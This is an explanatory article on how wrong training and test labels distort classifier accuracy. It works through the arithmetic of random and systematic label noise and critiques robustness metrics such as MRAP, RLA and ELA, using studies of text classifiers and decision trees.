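# Measuring how well models withstand wrong training labels, and why accuracy alone misleads

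## Wrong labels and what an accuracy figure counts

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. Almost every classifier in use today learned its task from labelled examples, and some of those labels were wrong. Wrong labels in a dataset are called label noise, whatever their cause, and the share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate, written η (eta). Robustness to label noise is how little a model's accuracy on the true labels falls when its training labels contain errors. Theorists have worked on the problem since the 1980s. The present method of measuring robustness across families of text classifiers dates from 2022, when Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral trained ten of them on deliberately flipped labels.

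Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the recorded labels. If some of those labels are wrong, accuracy can be lower or higher than the share of answers that are correct.

### Training, validation and test sets

In supervised training, a model receives inputs paired with labels. It makes a prediction for each input, a loss function expresses the mismatch between prediction and label as a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that number. This process covers the whole training set, often many times. The loss function compares predictions only with the recorded labels, so it handles wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

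A high score on the training set is weak evidence that a model has learned a general rule, because a large enough model can fit individual labels without learning a rule that predicts them (memorisation). Developers therefore hold back two sets of examples. They use the validation set, also called a development set, to compare candidate models, choose settings and decide when to stop training, and the test set to calculate the final figure. RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, has 320,000 pages for training and 40,000 each for validation and test (Larson and Leach, 2026, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*).

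The training, validation and test sets usually come from one pool of data. The same people or the same script labelled everything before the data was split, so a mistake in the labelling instructions affects the labels in all three sets.

### Where wrong labels come from

Careful labelling by experts is expensive, and many large datasets do without it. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual substitutes as crowdworkers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the text around an image on a web page. Both give unreliable labels, and even specialists find some cases hard. The paper cites noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% for real datasets. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives a more general estimate of roughly 5%. These figures depend heavily on who or what did the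 labelling.

Automatic labelling produces different kinds of errors from human labelling. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) describes two common methods, web scraping and hand-written rules that encode expert knowledge. A faulty rule repeats the same mistake every time its condition holds, whereas a tired annotator makes occasional mistakes. Language models now produce labels too, and they introduce their own errors.

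RVL-CDIP shows how hard it can be to decide which labels are wrong. Its pages come from an archive of documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which was not assembled for machine learning, and the dataset's creators never published definitions of its 16 categories. Larson and Leach wrote definitions, and seven annotators spent about two years checking all 400,000 pages against them. They judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, with rates of 31% among letters and 1.5% among résumés. About half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the 16 categories, so they have no true label. Another 1.5% of all pages fit two or more categories. Larson and Leach admit that a second team would draw some boundaries differently, particularly the one between letters and memos. The arithmetic below assumes that every example has exactly one true label, which is only approximately true of real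 data.

Attackers can also feed bad training data to a classifier. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists this as one of the three broad types of attack on such systems.

### Types of label noise

The effect of wrong labels on a score depends on which examples are mislabeled. Most of the illustrations here come from *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark of label errors in tables of data about people.

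Random label noise gives every example the same probability of being mislabeled. For example, a clerk at a lender might occasionally type "won't repay" instead of "will repay", and be equally likely to do so for any applicant. When there are more than two categories, each wrong category is also equally likely.

In class-conditional noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. Jackson and colleagues imagine food-stamp records in which strict recertification causes recipients to appear as non-recipients more often than the reverse. With several classes, a table of the probabilities for each pair of true and recorded labels describes the noise completely. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which is more likely to be labelled "cat" than "fish".

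Biased noise concentrates on examples of a certain kind. If clinicians assume too readily that overweight patients have diabetes, for example, the wrong labels will mostly be diabetes diagnoses given to patients with a high body-mass index who don't have the disease, and the rest of the records will stay clean. Jackson and colleagues use the term only for errors that, like these, depend on both a feature of the example and its true class.

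Label poisoning is label noise that someone adds on purpose to make the trained model worse. A spammer who opens hundreds of accounts and marks his own messages "not spam" is poisoning any filter that learns from those reports. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, defines poisoning more narrowly. A poisoner can make a limited number of changes and chooses which examples to change, whereas under noise, where an error may occur depends on chance. By that definition, flipping labels at random with bad intent would not count as poisoning. This difference matters because a saboteur's motive affects a score only through the labels he picks.

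Much of the research literature assumes that label errors are random or class-conditional. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), researchers make these assumptions because the assumptions are simple and nobody understands very well how annotation errors arise.

### Three accuracies

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, distinguish three quantities that are often all called accuracy. Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the model agrees with the recorded label. Noisy accuracy is the share of held-out examples on which the model agrees with the recorded label, which may be wrong. Clean accuracy, which people generally want, is the share of held-out examples on which the model gives the true label.

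Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, illustrate clean and noisy accuracy with eight images scraped from the web and labelled as chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that labels only the four real dogs as chihuahuas has a clean accuracy of 100% and a noisy accuracy of 50%.

Training accuracy can differ from both. Chen and colleagues consider a toy problem with eight possible inputs, four in each of two classes, and a one-in-four chance that any label is wrong. In one draw of eight training examples, one for each input, two labels are wrong. The classifier that fits this sample best reproduces the wrong labels, so its training accuracy is 100% and its clean accuracy is 75%. In a draw of 32 examples, each input appears several times, and its right label is more common than its wrong one. The best-fitting classifier now matches only 75% of its training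 labels, but its clean accuracy is 100%. Ranking the two classifiers by training accuracy would therefore put the one with lower clean accuracy first.

On fresh examples with the same noise, the second classifier would agree with the recorded label 75% of the time, because it is always right and 75% of the labels are right. The first would agree 62.5% of the time, by a calculation that holds quite generally.

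### Independent errors make a good model look worse

Take two classes, random noise at rate η in the held-out set, and a model with clean accuracy a. The model can agree with a recorded label in two ways:

- The model is right and the label is right. This happens with probability a(1 − η).
- The model is wrong and the label is wrong. With only two classes they must then be wrong in the same way, and this happens with probability (1 − a)η.

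The sum is the noisy accuracy:

noisy accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + a(1 − 2η)

If a model is right 90% of the time and 20% of the test labels are wrong, this gives a measured accuracy of 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.74. The 16-point drop is due entirely to the wrong labels. Diochnos proves the same relation for error rates, a result that goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. The noisy error equals η plus the clean error times (1 − 2η), which here is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.26.

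With K classes, a wrong prediction matches a wrong label only if both land on the same wrong class, which under evenly spread noise has a chance of 1 in K − 1. The formula becomes

noisy accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η/(K − 1)

and for ten classes the same model scores about 0.722. Toner and Storkey, who state the K-class relation in terms of error, checked it on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 36% of the labels corrupted at random and plotted noisy against clean accuracy after every pass through the data. The points lie almost exactly on the predicted line. A flawless digit reader would have scored 64% on those labels.

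The derivation does not involve the training labels. Errors in them may well lower a, but the formula only describes how the reported figure depends on a and the held-out labels. It assumes that errors in the held-out labels are independent of the model's mistakes, which is guaranteed when the errors are random and the model has not seen the data.

The factor (1 − 2η) also shrinks the differences between models. Two models 5 points apart in clean accuracy differ by 3 points on the noisy set at a noise rate of 20%, and by 1 point at 40%. A developer who knows η, and has good reason to believe the noise is random, can invert the formula to recover the clean accuracy, a = (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.90. Inverting the formula also increases the sampling error. By the bound that Chen and colleagues derive, 1,000 noisy validation examples give 99% confidence that the underlying noisy accuracy is no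 more than 4.8 points below the measured one. At η = 0.20, those 4.8 points become 8 points of clean accuracy.

Random label errors in the held-out set lower the measured accuracy of any model worth deploying. If a two-class model is worse than a coin toss, they raise its score towards 50% instead, but that case seldom matters in practice.

### Shared errors make a bad model look better

Now suppose the errors follow a rule. A company labels its email with a script that marks every message containing an unsubscribe link as spam. The script mislabels only the newsletters that people asked for, which make up 10% of the mail. It labels both the training and validation data.

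A model trained on these labels can learn the script's rule, since the link is in the text. On 1,000 validation emails, it matches every recorded label and scores 100%, but it classifies only 900 of the emails correctly. A perfect model, which delivers the newsletters, matches 900 labels and scores 90%. If the company chose by validation accuracy, it would install the model that discards its customers' newsletters. More validation data labeled by the same script would make the company more confident in the wrong model.

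The noise rate here is lower than in the earlier example, so the amount of noise cannot explain why the score is now too high. The explanation is the overlap between the model's mistakes and the labels' mistakes. For two classes, whatever the type of noise,

noisy error = clean error + η − 2 × (share of examples on which model and label are both wrong)

because an example counts against the model when exactly one of the two is wrong. Under random noise the overlap is just the product of the two error rates, and the earlier formula comes back.

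| Two-class case | Labels wrong | Model wrong | Both wrong | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | 20% | 10% | 2% | 90% | 74% |
| Model errs only where labels do | 20% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Model has learned the labelling rule | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Perfect model, same labels | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

In the second row, the model and the annotators make mistakes on the same difficult examples, and the accuracy measured on noisy labels happens to be correct. The first two rows have the same noise rate and the same clean accuracy, yet their scores differ by 16 points. Measured accuracy is inflated when the model reproduces more than half of the wrong labels in the held-out set. With random noise, only a model that is wrong more than half the time does this. But a competent model can do it when the label errors depend on the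 input, because it can learn those errors from the training data.

RVL-CDIP is a large real dataset with systematic label errors. Of the 3,878 pages that Larson and Leach moved out of the letter category, 84% were memos. The errors follow the same pattern in the training, validation and test sets. If they were random, even a perfect model would score only about 89.5%, but the best published result is 98.8%. If the test pages are mislabelled at the same rate as the whole collection, then even if all of that model's disagreements with the recorded labels fell on mislabelled pages, it still reproduced the wrong label on nearly nine in ten of them.

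Some of this has causes other than a mistaken idea of what a letter is. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Most pages also carry identification codes from the litigation, which reflect the page's place in the archive, and that place correlates with the recorded label. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, models that see only the page image lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on pages with no single settled label, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. So a model can learn a rule unrelated to the page's content, as long as something in the input predicts the recorded label.

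In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) also report that systematic labelling errors in both the training and validation sets can make a model's evaluation misleading. One of them works for a data-labelling company and so has an interest in the finding, but the arithmetic above also gives reason to expect it.

Software for finding label errors can miss most of them. A common method, confident learning, flags labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions. If the model learned from the same faulty labels, its predictions are unlikely to conflict with them. On the RVL-CDIP test set, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, while human reviewers found 11.8% of labels wrong or doubtful. The method caught between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels.

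## Ten text classifiers trained on flipped labels

Around 2020, the evidence on robustness favoured pretrained transformers. A transformer is a neural network that represents each word using the words around it, and a pretrained one has learned from a large body of unlabelled text before it is trained on labelled examples. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues found that transformers lost much less accuracy than older models on text that differed from their training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested the same models but changed the training labels instead of the inputs.

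The paper concludes that transformers were the most accurate of the ten classifiers but not the most robust. That conclusion rests on MRAP, a new metric with serious faults.

### The experiment

The simplest of the ten models is a bag of words, which uses the words in a review and ignores their order. Six more start from ready-made word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Mishra and colleagues fed each of two sets of vectors, word2vec and GloVe, into three kinds of network. The first averages the vectors. The second, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the words in order and keeps a running memory. The third, a convolutional neural network (CNN), scans short runs of neighbouring words. The last three models are pretrained transformers: BERT in a base and a large size, and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on a larger and more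 varied body of text.

All ten classified film reviews as positive or negative. One dataset, SST-2, has labels from human annotators. In the other, IMDB, a review is negative if its writer gave the film 4 out of 10 or less and positive at 7 or more, and reviews in between are excluded. Even the "0%" condition contains a little noise, because some of IMDB's original labels are wrong. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) sent 1,310 IMDB reviews with suspect labels to crowdworkers, five per review, and at least three workers agreed on a different label for 183 of them.

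Mishra and colleagues then flipped 0, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the training labels and, by their account, left the evaluation labels alone. They picked the labels at random, so the experiment tests random label noise rather than deliberate sabotage, although they call the flipped labels poisoned data and mention users who mislead on purpose. They lightly tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data to get the best validation accuracy. This gave every model some help from correct labels, which a developer with only noisy data would not have. They report no repeated runs.

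### Accuracy by category

The main results group the ten models into four categories. Mishra and colleagues call the bag of words and the two averaging models "naive".

| Training labels flipped | Naive | LSTMs | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.96 | 86.25 | 84.29 | 94.25 |
| 30% | 75.40 | 82.93 | 67.83 | 80.39 |
| 50% | 49.49 | 49.66 | 49.71 | 50.43 |
| 70% | 69.83 | 83.01 | 75.04 | 77.00 |
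| 90% | 79.95 | 85.95 | 81.48 | 94.04 |

With clean labels, the transformers lead the LSTMs by 8 points. When 30% of the labels are wrong, the transformers lose 13.9 points and the LSTMs lose 3.3. By these figures, the LSTMs are ahead at 30% and 70% flipping, although Mishra and colleagues write that transformers have the higher validation accuracy at every level.

In the 50% row, half the labels are flipped at random. With two classes, the recorded labels then carry no information about the true ones, so every model ends up near 50% accuracy and the row can't be used to tell which model is better.

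The model behind each column can also change from row to row. The appendix figures show that each cell holds the score of the best model in its category at that noise level. The transformers' 94.25 is RoBERTa's score and their 80.39 is BERT-base's, so the "fall" of 13.9 points is the difference between two models. In the appendix, RoBERTa fell from 94.25 to 69.75 and BERT-base from 91.36 to 80.39. In the naive column, 81.96 is from the bag of words and 75.40 is from the word2vec average.

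There is a second appendix table, which lists the "maximum validation accuracy" of each model, and it disagrees with the first.

| Model | Maximum, 0% | Maximum, 30% | Maximum, 70% | Category figures, 0% | Category figures, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.58 | 64.72 | 63.23 | 81.96 | 62.43 |
| word2vec average | 80.76 | 80.53 | 80.07 | 79.04 | 75.40 |
| GloVe average | 83.75 | 79.27 | 77.43 | 79.14 | 66.33 |
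| word2vec LSTM | 86.25 | 82.93 | 83.09 | 86.25 | 82.93 |
| GloVe LSTM | 85.91 | 81.67 | 81.35 | 85.74 | 81.27 |
| word2vec CNN | 89.52 | 72.78 | 76.45 | 84.29 | 65.36 |
| GloVe CNN | 90.79 | 72.92 | 75.89 | 84.18 | 67.83 |
| BERT-base | 91.36 | 80.39 | 83.12 | 91.36 | 80.39 |
| BERT-large | 93.65 | 87.97 | 89.35 | 92.74 | 72.47 |
| RoBERTa | 94.85 | 88.65 | 50.86 | 94.25 | 69.75 |

Of the fifty pairs of figures across all five noise levels, eight agree exactly. In the other 42, the category figure is lower than the maximum, by up to 18.9 points. Mishra and colleagues do not say what the maximum is taken over or why the two sets differ. The difference matters because a developer who expects 30% wrong labels would choose RoBERTa based on the maxima but an LSTM based on the category figures.

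### Why accuracy recovers beyond 50% flips

Accuracy climbs again once more than half of the labels are wrong, and with 90% flipped, the transformers score almost as well as they do with clean labels. Mishra and colleagues reasonably explain this as a flip in how the models interpret the labels. If 90% of positive reviews are labeled "negative" and 90% of negative reviews are labeled "positive", a model will learn to call praise negative about as well as it would have learned the correct rule from labels with 10% noise.

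It does not explain the score, though. A model that has learned the inverted rule gets nearly everything wrong on an evaluation set with true labels, so RoBERTa would have scored about 6% at 90% flips, not 94.04%. The evaluation must in effect have used inverted labels at 70% and 90% flips. Mishra and colleagues say they followed the same flipping procedure "in reverse" for those two levels, and this may be what they mean.

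If so, the five levels amount to only four. Training on 70% flipped labels and scoring against inverted labels is the same experiment as training on 30% flipped labels with the two class names swapped, and 90% is likewise the same as 10%. The study therefore accidentally repeats its most informative condition. The maximum scores of nine of the ten models differ by 0.2 to 3.7 points between the 30% and 70% runs, which gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

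RoBERTa, the tenth classifier, scored 88.65% with 30% of labels flipped and 50.86% with 70% flipped. RoBERTa and BERT-large also had maximum scores of 50.86% at 50% flips, where the word2vec LSTM scored 49.14%. These two values add up to exactly 100%, as they would if some models labeled every review positive and others labeled every review negative. The most likely explanation for RoBERTa's score at 70% is that training failed in that run, which another run with a different random starting point could have tested. The category table doesn't show this score because it lists BERT-large's result for transformers at 70%.

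### MRAP and its normalised form

To turn these accuracies into a single robustness score, Mishra and colleagues defined the *Mean Rate of Change of Accuracy with Change in Poisoning*, or MRAP. It works on the steps between neighbouring noise levels, here 0 to 30, 30 to 50, 50 to 70 and 70 to 90%. For a step that starts below 50% flips, the score is

R = (previous noise − new noise) / (previous accuracy − new accuracy)

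and for a step that starts at 50% or above, it is

R = (new accuracy − previous accuracy) / (previous noise − new noise)

MRAP is the mean of the four step scores, averaged over the datasets. The normalised version, NMRAP, rescales the results so that the lowest model in the comparison gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

NMRAP = (MRAP − lowest MRAP) / (highest MRAP − lowest MRAP)

The numerator is noise on the way down to 50% and accuracy on the way back up, evidently because a robust model should lose little accuracy for each extra point of noise and then recover it quickly.

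Take the LSTMs' first step. Accuracy falls from 86.25 to 82.93, and the formula gives (0 − 30)/3.32 = −9.04. As printed, it gives a negative number for every step in the category table, because noise always rises from one level to the next. The published scores are all positive, so Mishra and colleagues evidently used magnitudes. Doing the same with the category table gives:

| Category | 0 to 30% | 30 to 50% | 50 to 70% | 70 to 90% | Mean | Published MRAP | Published NMRAP |
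|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 9.04 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.15 | 2.86 | 245.07 | 1 |
| Naive | 4.57 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 1.72 | 136.12 | 0.31 |
| Transformers | 2.16 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 110.02 | 0.14 |
| CNNs | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 1.13 | 87.44 | 0 |

The values calculated by hand are in the same order as the published values, but the published values are 77 to 88 times as large, depending on the category. Because this ratio varies, a change of scale can't explain the difference. Averaging over two datasets may account for some of it, but the paper doesn't give the accuracies for each dataset.

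The LSTMs' first step, 30/3.32, makes up about four fifths of their total. Their win therefore depends on the difference between two accuracies, each apparently from a single run.

### What is wrong with the metric

The two branches of the formula are inverse ratios. One is in points of noise per point of accuracy and the other in points of accuracy per point of noise, so their average has no meaningful unit. If someone enters accuracy as a fraction (0.9425) and noise as a percentage (30), the early steps become 100 times larger and the late ones 100 times smaller. The CNNs then score 73.2 and the transformers 70.8, so the bottom two categories change places even though the data are the same.

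The second step favors models that have already lost the most accuracy by 30% flips, because every model ends at about 50% accuracy when half of the labels are flipped. That is why the CNNs, which did worst at 30% flips, have the best score in the second column. A hypothetical classifier that scores 85% on clean labels, 51% at 30% flips, 50% at 50% and 85% again at 90% has collapsed under moderate noise, yet its MRAP is 5.66, about twice that of the LSTMs.

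The last two steps, from 50% to 70% flips and from 70% to 90%, each divide a change in accuracy by 20. Adding them cancels the accuracy at 70%, so RoBERTa's failed run has no effect on its MRAP. Their sum is the change in accuracy from 50% to 90% flips, divided by 20. Since 90% flips amount to 10% noise, half of the score's steps mostly measure how accurate a model is under light noise.

The score's most serious fault is that it divides by a difference in accuracy that can be close to zero. The word2vec average's maximum accuracy falls from 80.76% on clean labels to 80.53% with 30% of labels flipped, a drop of 0.23 points, so its score for this step is 30/0.23 = 130. RoBERTa's maximum falls by 6.20 points, which gives a score of 4.8. But RoBERTa still classifies 88.65% of reviews correctly at that noise level, 8 points more than the word2vec average, so few people would choose the word2vec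 average for its robustness.

A fall of 0.23 points is also too small to measure reliably. An accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of roughly 0.25 points even on 25,000 reviews, the size of IMDB's test set, and training adds further variation. The equivalent run at 70% flips scored 80.07, which would reduce the step from 130 to 43. Using the same model's category figures, 79.04 and 75.40, would reduce it to 8. Normalising makes the problem worse, because NMRAP computed from the maxima is 1 for the word2vec average and between 0 and 0.06 for the other nine models.

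The sign also causes trouble when accuracy rises. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes tests of three language models on a different collection of reviews, with flipped training labels and a clean test set. With 30% of the labels flipped, GPT-2 fell from 91.33% to 88.82% and Qwen2 from 94.41% to 81.62%, but Llama-2 rose from 94.12% to 95.12%. The rise is probably chance, since Llama-2 had scored 91.62% with only 20% of the labels flipped. The printed formula would give Llama-2 a step of +30 and the other two models negative scores. Using magnitudes instead would count a one-point gain the same as a one-point loss.

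The metric is so unstable that the ranking of individual models depends on which figures are used to calculate it. Mishra and colleagues report that the word2vec average has the highest NMRAP of all ten models. They also report that BERT-base beats RoBERTa, and they take this as a sign that more pretraining data does not necessarily help. When NMRAP is calculated from the maxima, the word2vec average still ranks first, but RoBERTa beats BERT-base, 1.88 to 1.33. When it is calculated from the category figures, BERT-base beats RoBERTa, 1.34 to 1.11, but the word2vec LSTM ranks first.

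No later paper seems to have adopted or criticised MRAP. The 2026 experiments on language models instead give the clean accuracy at each noise level, which is easier to interpret.

### A filter that could not find the flipped labels

Mishra and colleagues also tried to use a transformer to find the wrong labels. They adapted AFLite, an algorithm built for nearly the opposite purpose. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had used it in *WinoGrande*, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, to remove any puzzle that a program could solve by a shortcut. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 puzzles and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Then they trained 64 simple linear classifiers on random subsets of 10,000 embeddings and counted how often the classifiers solved each held-out puzzle. In every round they deleted up to 500 of the most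 predictable puzzles, as long as the classifiers had solved those at least 75% of the time.

The modified version, AFPLite, deletes the least predictable examples. The reasoning is that a flipped label should be hard to predict, because it contradicts what similar reviews have taught the classifiers. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 10% of the data and compute embeddings for the rest.
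2. Draw a random training subset, fit two simple classifiers to it (a support vector machine and a logistic regression), and test them on the remaining examples. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of tests in which the classifiers predicted its recorded label.
4. Delete up to a set number of examples whose score is below a threshold, and start again with what is left.

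Mishra and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 1, but the filter did not remove only flipped labels at any setting. The ratio of flipped to unflipped examples was nearly the same across the range of scores. With 10% of the labels flipped, an even spread would put about 11 flipped examples in each bin for every 100 unflipped ones, and the bins between 0.1 and 0.9 had 9.3 to 12.4. With 5% flipped, the expected number was 5.3 per 100, and the bins between 0.1 and 1 had 3.9 to 5.3. With 1% flipped, there was a faint signal in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2, which had 3.25 flipped examples per 100 against an expected 1. They also tried flipping 50% of the labels, a level at which no method that relies on the labels could succeed.

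The even spread of flipped examples across the score range suggests that the simple classifiers were guessing, which undercuts the paper's conclusion that noisy labels defeat transformers. A flipped example gets a low score whenever the classifiers are right about the review. If they were right about 85% of the reviews and consistent from one test to the next, 85% of flipped examples should score low, along with the 15% of unflipped ones that the classifiers get wrong. At 10% noise, the lower half of the range would then hold about 63 flipped examples per 100 unflipped, and the upper half about 2. For random flips in a two-class task, the spread can be even only if the classifiers are right about half the time.

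But RoBERTa reached 88.65% on one of these tasks with 30% of its labels flipped, so linear classifiers on its embeddings should do far better than guess at 10%. Something probably went wrong earlier, either in the fine-tuning on a tenth of the data or in the code. At this point, the printed pseudocode computes the predictability score under one name but filters by another, which it never sets.

Other researchers have used pretrained transformers to find wrong labels quite easily. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to recognise names in news text after corrupting 10 to 50% of the labels at random. They stopped after four passes through the data, split the training examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and flagged the high-loss group as mislabelled. At 10% noise, 92% of the flagged labels were wrong, and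 they included 96% of all the wrong labels. At 50% noise, both figures were above 97%. The task has several classes, so the correct label can still be the most common one when half are corrupted.

Chong and colleagues worked with IMDB, one of the two datasets in the 2022 study. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer, and had crowdworkers check the held-out reviews with the highest loss. About 68% of the flagged reviews were mislabeled, compared with 41% for confident learning, the established method, applied to a simpler word-vector model. Randomly flipped labels, the kind of noise AFPLite failed on, were easier to find in their experiments than human annotators' errors. The flipped labels had distinctly high losses, while the losses for human errors overlapped with those for correct labels.

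Some wrong labels are easy to predict, however. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested the original AFLite algorithm on artificial data in which most points carried an extra feature that gave away their class, and flipped the labels of some of those points. AFLite deletes the examples that are easiest to predict, and it removed most of the flipped ones, probably because the extra feature matched the recorded label and so let the simple classifiers predict it easily. For the same reason, a filter that looks for hard examples would miss a labelling script's systematic errors, even if it worked perfectly on random flips.

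### Is one counterexample enough?

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two datasets and that real noise can be more complex than flipped labels. They defend the study on the grounds that they are reporting a negative result, and that a single counterexample can disprove a general claim, as in a mathematical argument.

One sound exception is enough to establish the title's claim that pretrained transformers do not always improve robustness. The abstract makes a broader claim, that pretrained transformers provide less robust representations than traditional models, and one exception is not enough to establish that.

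The counterexample also has to reflect a real difference in accuracy. Measured accuracies vary between runs, so it can't be checked by calculation alone, as a mathematical counterexample can. Repeating the runs is the usual way to show that a difference is more than chance.

Even without MRAP, the LSTMs do well in both appendix tables if robustness means how little clean accuracy falls. At 30% flips they lose between 3.3 and 4.5 points, while the three transformers lose 5.7 to 11.0 points by the maxima and 11.0 to 24.5 by the category figures. The equivalent runs at 70% are less favourable to the LSTMs. BERT-large loses 4.3 points, which is less than the GloVe LSTM's 4.6 and only a little more than the word2vec LSTM's 3.2. Equivalent runs typically differ by a point or two, so the maxima don't show whether BERT-large is less robust than the LSTMs. But BERT-base looks less robust than the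 LSTMs in every comparison.

It is hard to judge how far this depends on the training recipe. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT goes through a long plateau before it begins to memorise wrong labels. A run that stopped on the plateau lost only 0.9% of its validation performance at 30% noise. Their task was different, but the contrast with losses of 11 points or more suggests that at least some of the 2022 transformers were trained for too long or were not trained properly.

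Mishra and colleagues count the simplicity of their noise as a strength, since a model that fails under random flips has failed an easy test. This argument has some merit, but a model that passes may still fail on realistic errors. Chong and colleagues trained DeBERTa to tag parts of speech in tweets with up to 20% of the labels wrong. Its accuracy on the true labels stayed high when the errors were random and fell steadily when they came from human annotators. *NoiseBench* (2024), a benchmark for recognising names in text, describes a related pattern, in which models memorise real label errors immediately and simulated ones only later. The LSTMs' small losses under random flips therefore don't guarantee that they would withstand human errors.

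The number of accuracy points a model loses doesn't show how accurate it was to begin with. RoBERTa can lose 6 points and still be more accurate than an LSTM that has lost 3. Two older measures, relative loss of accuracy (RLA) and equalised loss of accuracy (ELA), compare a model's accuracy after training on noisy labels with its accuracy after training on clean ones. They differ in how much a high clean-label accuracy improves the result.

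## Two older measures of accuracy loss

Relative loss of accuracy (RLA) is the fraction of its accuracy that a classifier loses when some of its training labels are wrong. Let A0 be its accuracy, in per cent, after training on the original labels, and Ax its accuracy after training with x% of them corrupted. The test labels stay uncorrupted in both cases. Then

RLA = (A0 − Ax) / A0

A classifier that falls from 90% to 81% has an RLA of 0.10, and lower is better. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, criticised this measure, which they had used themselves in 2011, and proposed equalised loss of accuracy (ELA) as a replacement:

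ELA = (100 − Ax) / A0

The same classifier has an ELA of 19/90, or 0.21. Lower is again better.

### The coin-flip objection

A classifier that guesses by coin toss between two equally common classes is right half the time, whatever labels it was trained on. A0 and Ax are both 50, so its RLA is 0, a perfect score. A classifier that falls from 100% to 96% has an RLA of 0.04 and ranks below the one that guesses. ELA sensibly ranks the accurate classifier first, with a score of 0.04 against 1 for guessing.

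Sáez and colleagues think that weak classifiers tend to get low RLA values because they learn too little from the labels for wrong ones to do much harm. RLA also turns negative when accuracy rises. A classifier that goes from 30% to 34% gets −0.13, which is a better score than the −0.05 for one that goes from 80% to 84%.

It isn't obvious that the coin counts against RLA. If robustness means how little accuracy falls, the coin really is perfectly robust, and 0 is the correct value. The example proves that robustness alone is a poor reason to choose a classifier. Sáez and colleagues more or less accept this, since they present ELA as a measure of "behavior with noise" that combines robustness with initial accuracy. Splitting the numerator into (A0 − Ax) + (100 − A0) separates the two parts:

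ELA = (A0 − Ax)/A0 + (100 − A0)/A0 = RLA + (100 − A0)/A0

The second term is the ratio of wrong to right answers before anyone corrupts a label. It is 1 for the coin and 0.11 for a classifier that starts at 90% accuracy.

The idea goes back to a 1994 measure by Kharin and Zhuk, which compared a classifier's error with the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the same problem. Nobody knows that minimum for real data, so Sáez and colleagues used a perfect classifier as the reference instead.

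### Decision trees and support vector machines on 32 datasets

Sáez and colleagues compared the two measures on two classifiers that they expected to react differently to noise. C4.5 builds a decision tree, a series of questions about an example's features, and then prunes branches that may only fit errors in the training data. A support vector machine (SVM) places the boundary between classes according to the training examples closest to it, so a single wrong label among those examples can move it.

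They trained both on 32 public datasets of 101 to 19,020 examples, first with the original labels and then with exactly 10% of the training labels changed at random to another class. They averaged each accuracy over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

| | C4.5 | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, original labels | 81.28 | 82.24 |
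| Mean accuracy, 10% corrupted | 80.37 | 78.50 |
| Mean RLA | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| Mean ELA | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Datasets on which it has the better RLA | 23 | 9 |
| Datasets on which it has the better ELA | 16 | 16 |

C4.5 has the better average on both measures, but on 13 of the 32 datasets one classifier has the better RLA and the other has the better ELA. On the vowel dataset, which has 11 classes, the SVM's accuracy falls from 99.33% to 87.11% and C4.5's falls from 78.59% to 74.91%. C4.5 has the better RLA, although it is still 12 points less accurate than the SVM after the corruption. The SVM has the better ELA, at 0.13 compared with 0.32 for C4.5.

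In Sáez and colleagues' results, the classifier with the better ELA also has the higher accuracy at 10% noise on all 32 datasets. This suggests a simpler reading of the 13 disagreements than theirs, which treats them all as failures of RLA. A reader choosing a classifier for such labels could have compared the two Ax values without using ELA.

The SVM's large losses may also be partly due to its settings. Sáez and colleagues used the same high penalty for misfitting training examples on every dataset, which makes the SVM more likely to fit wrong labels too. A lower penalty would probably have made it less sensitive to them.

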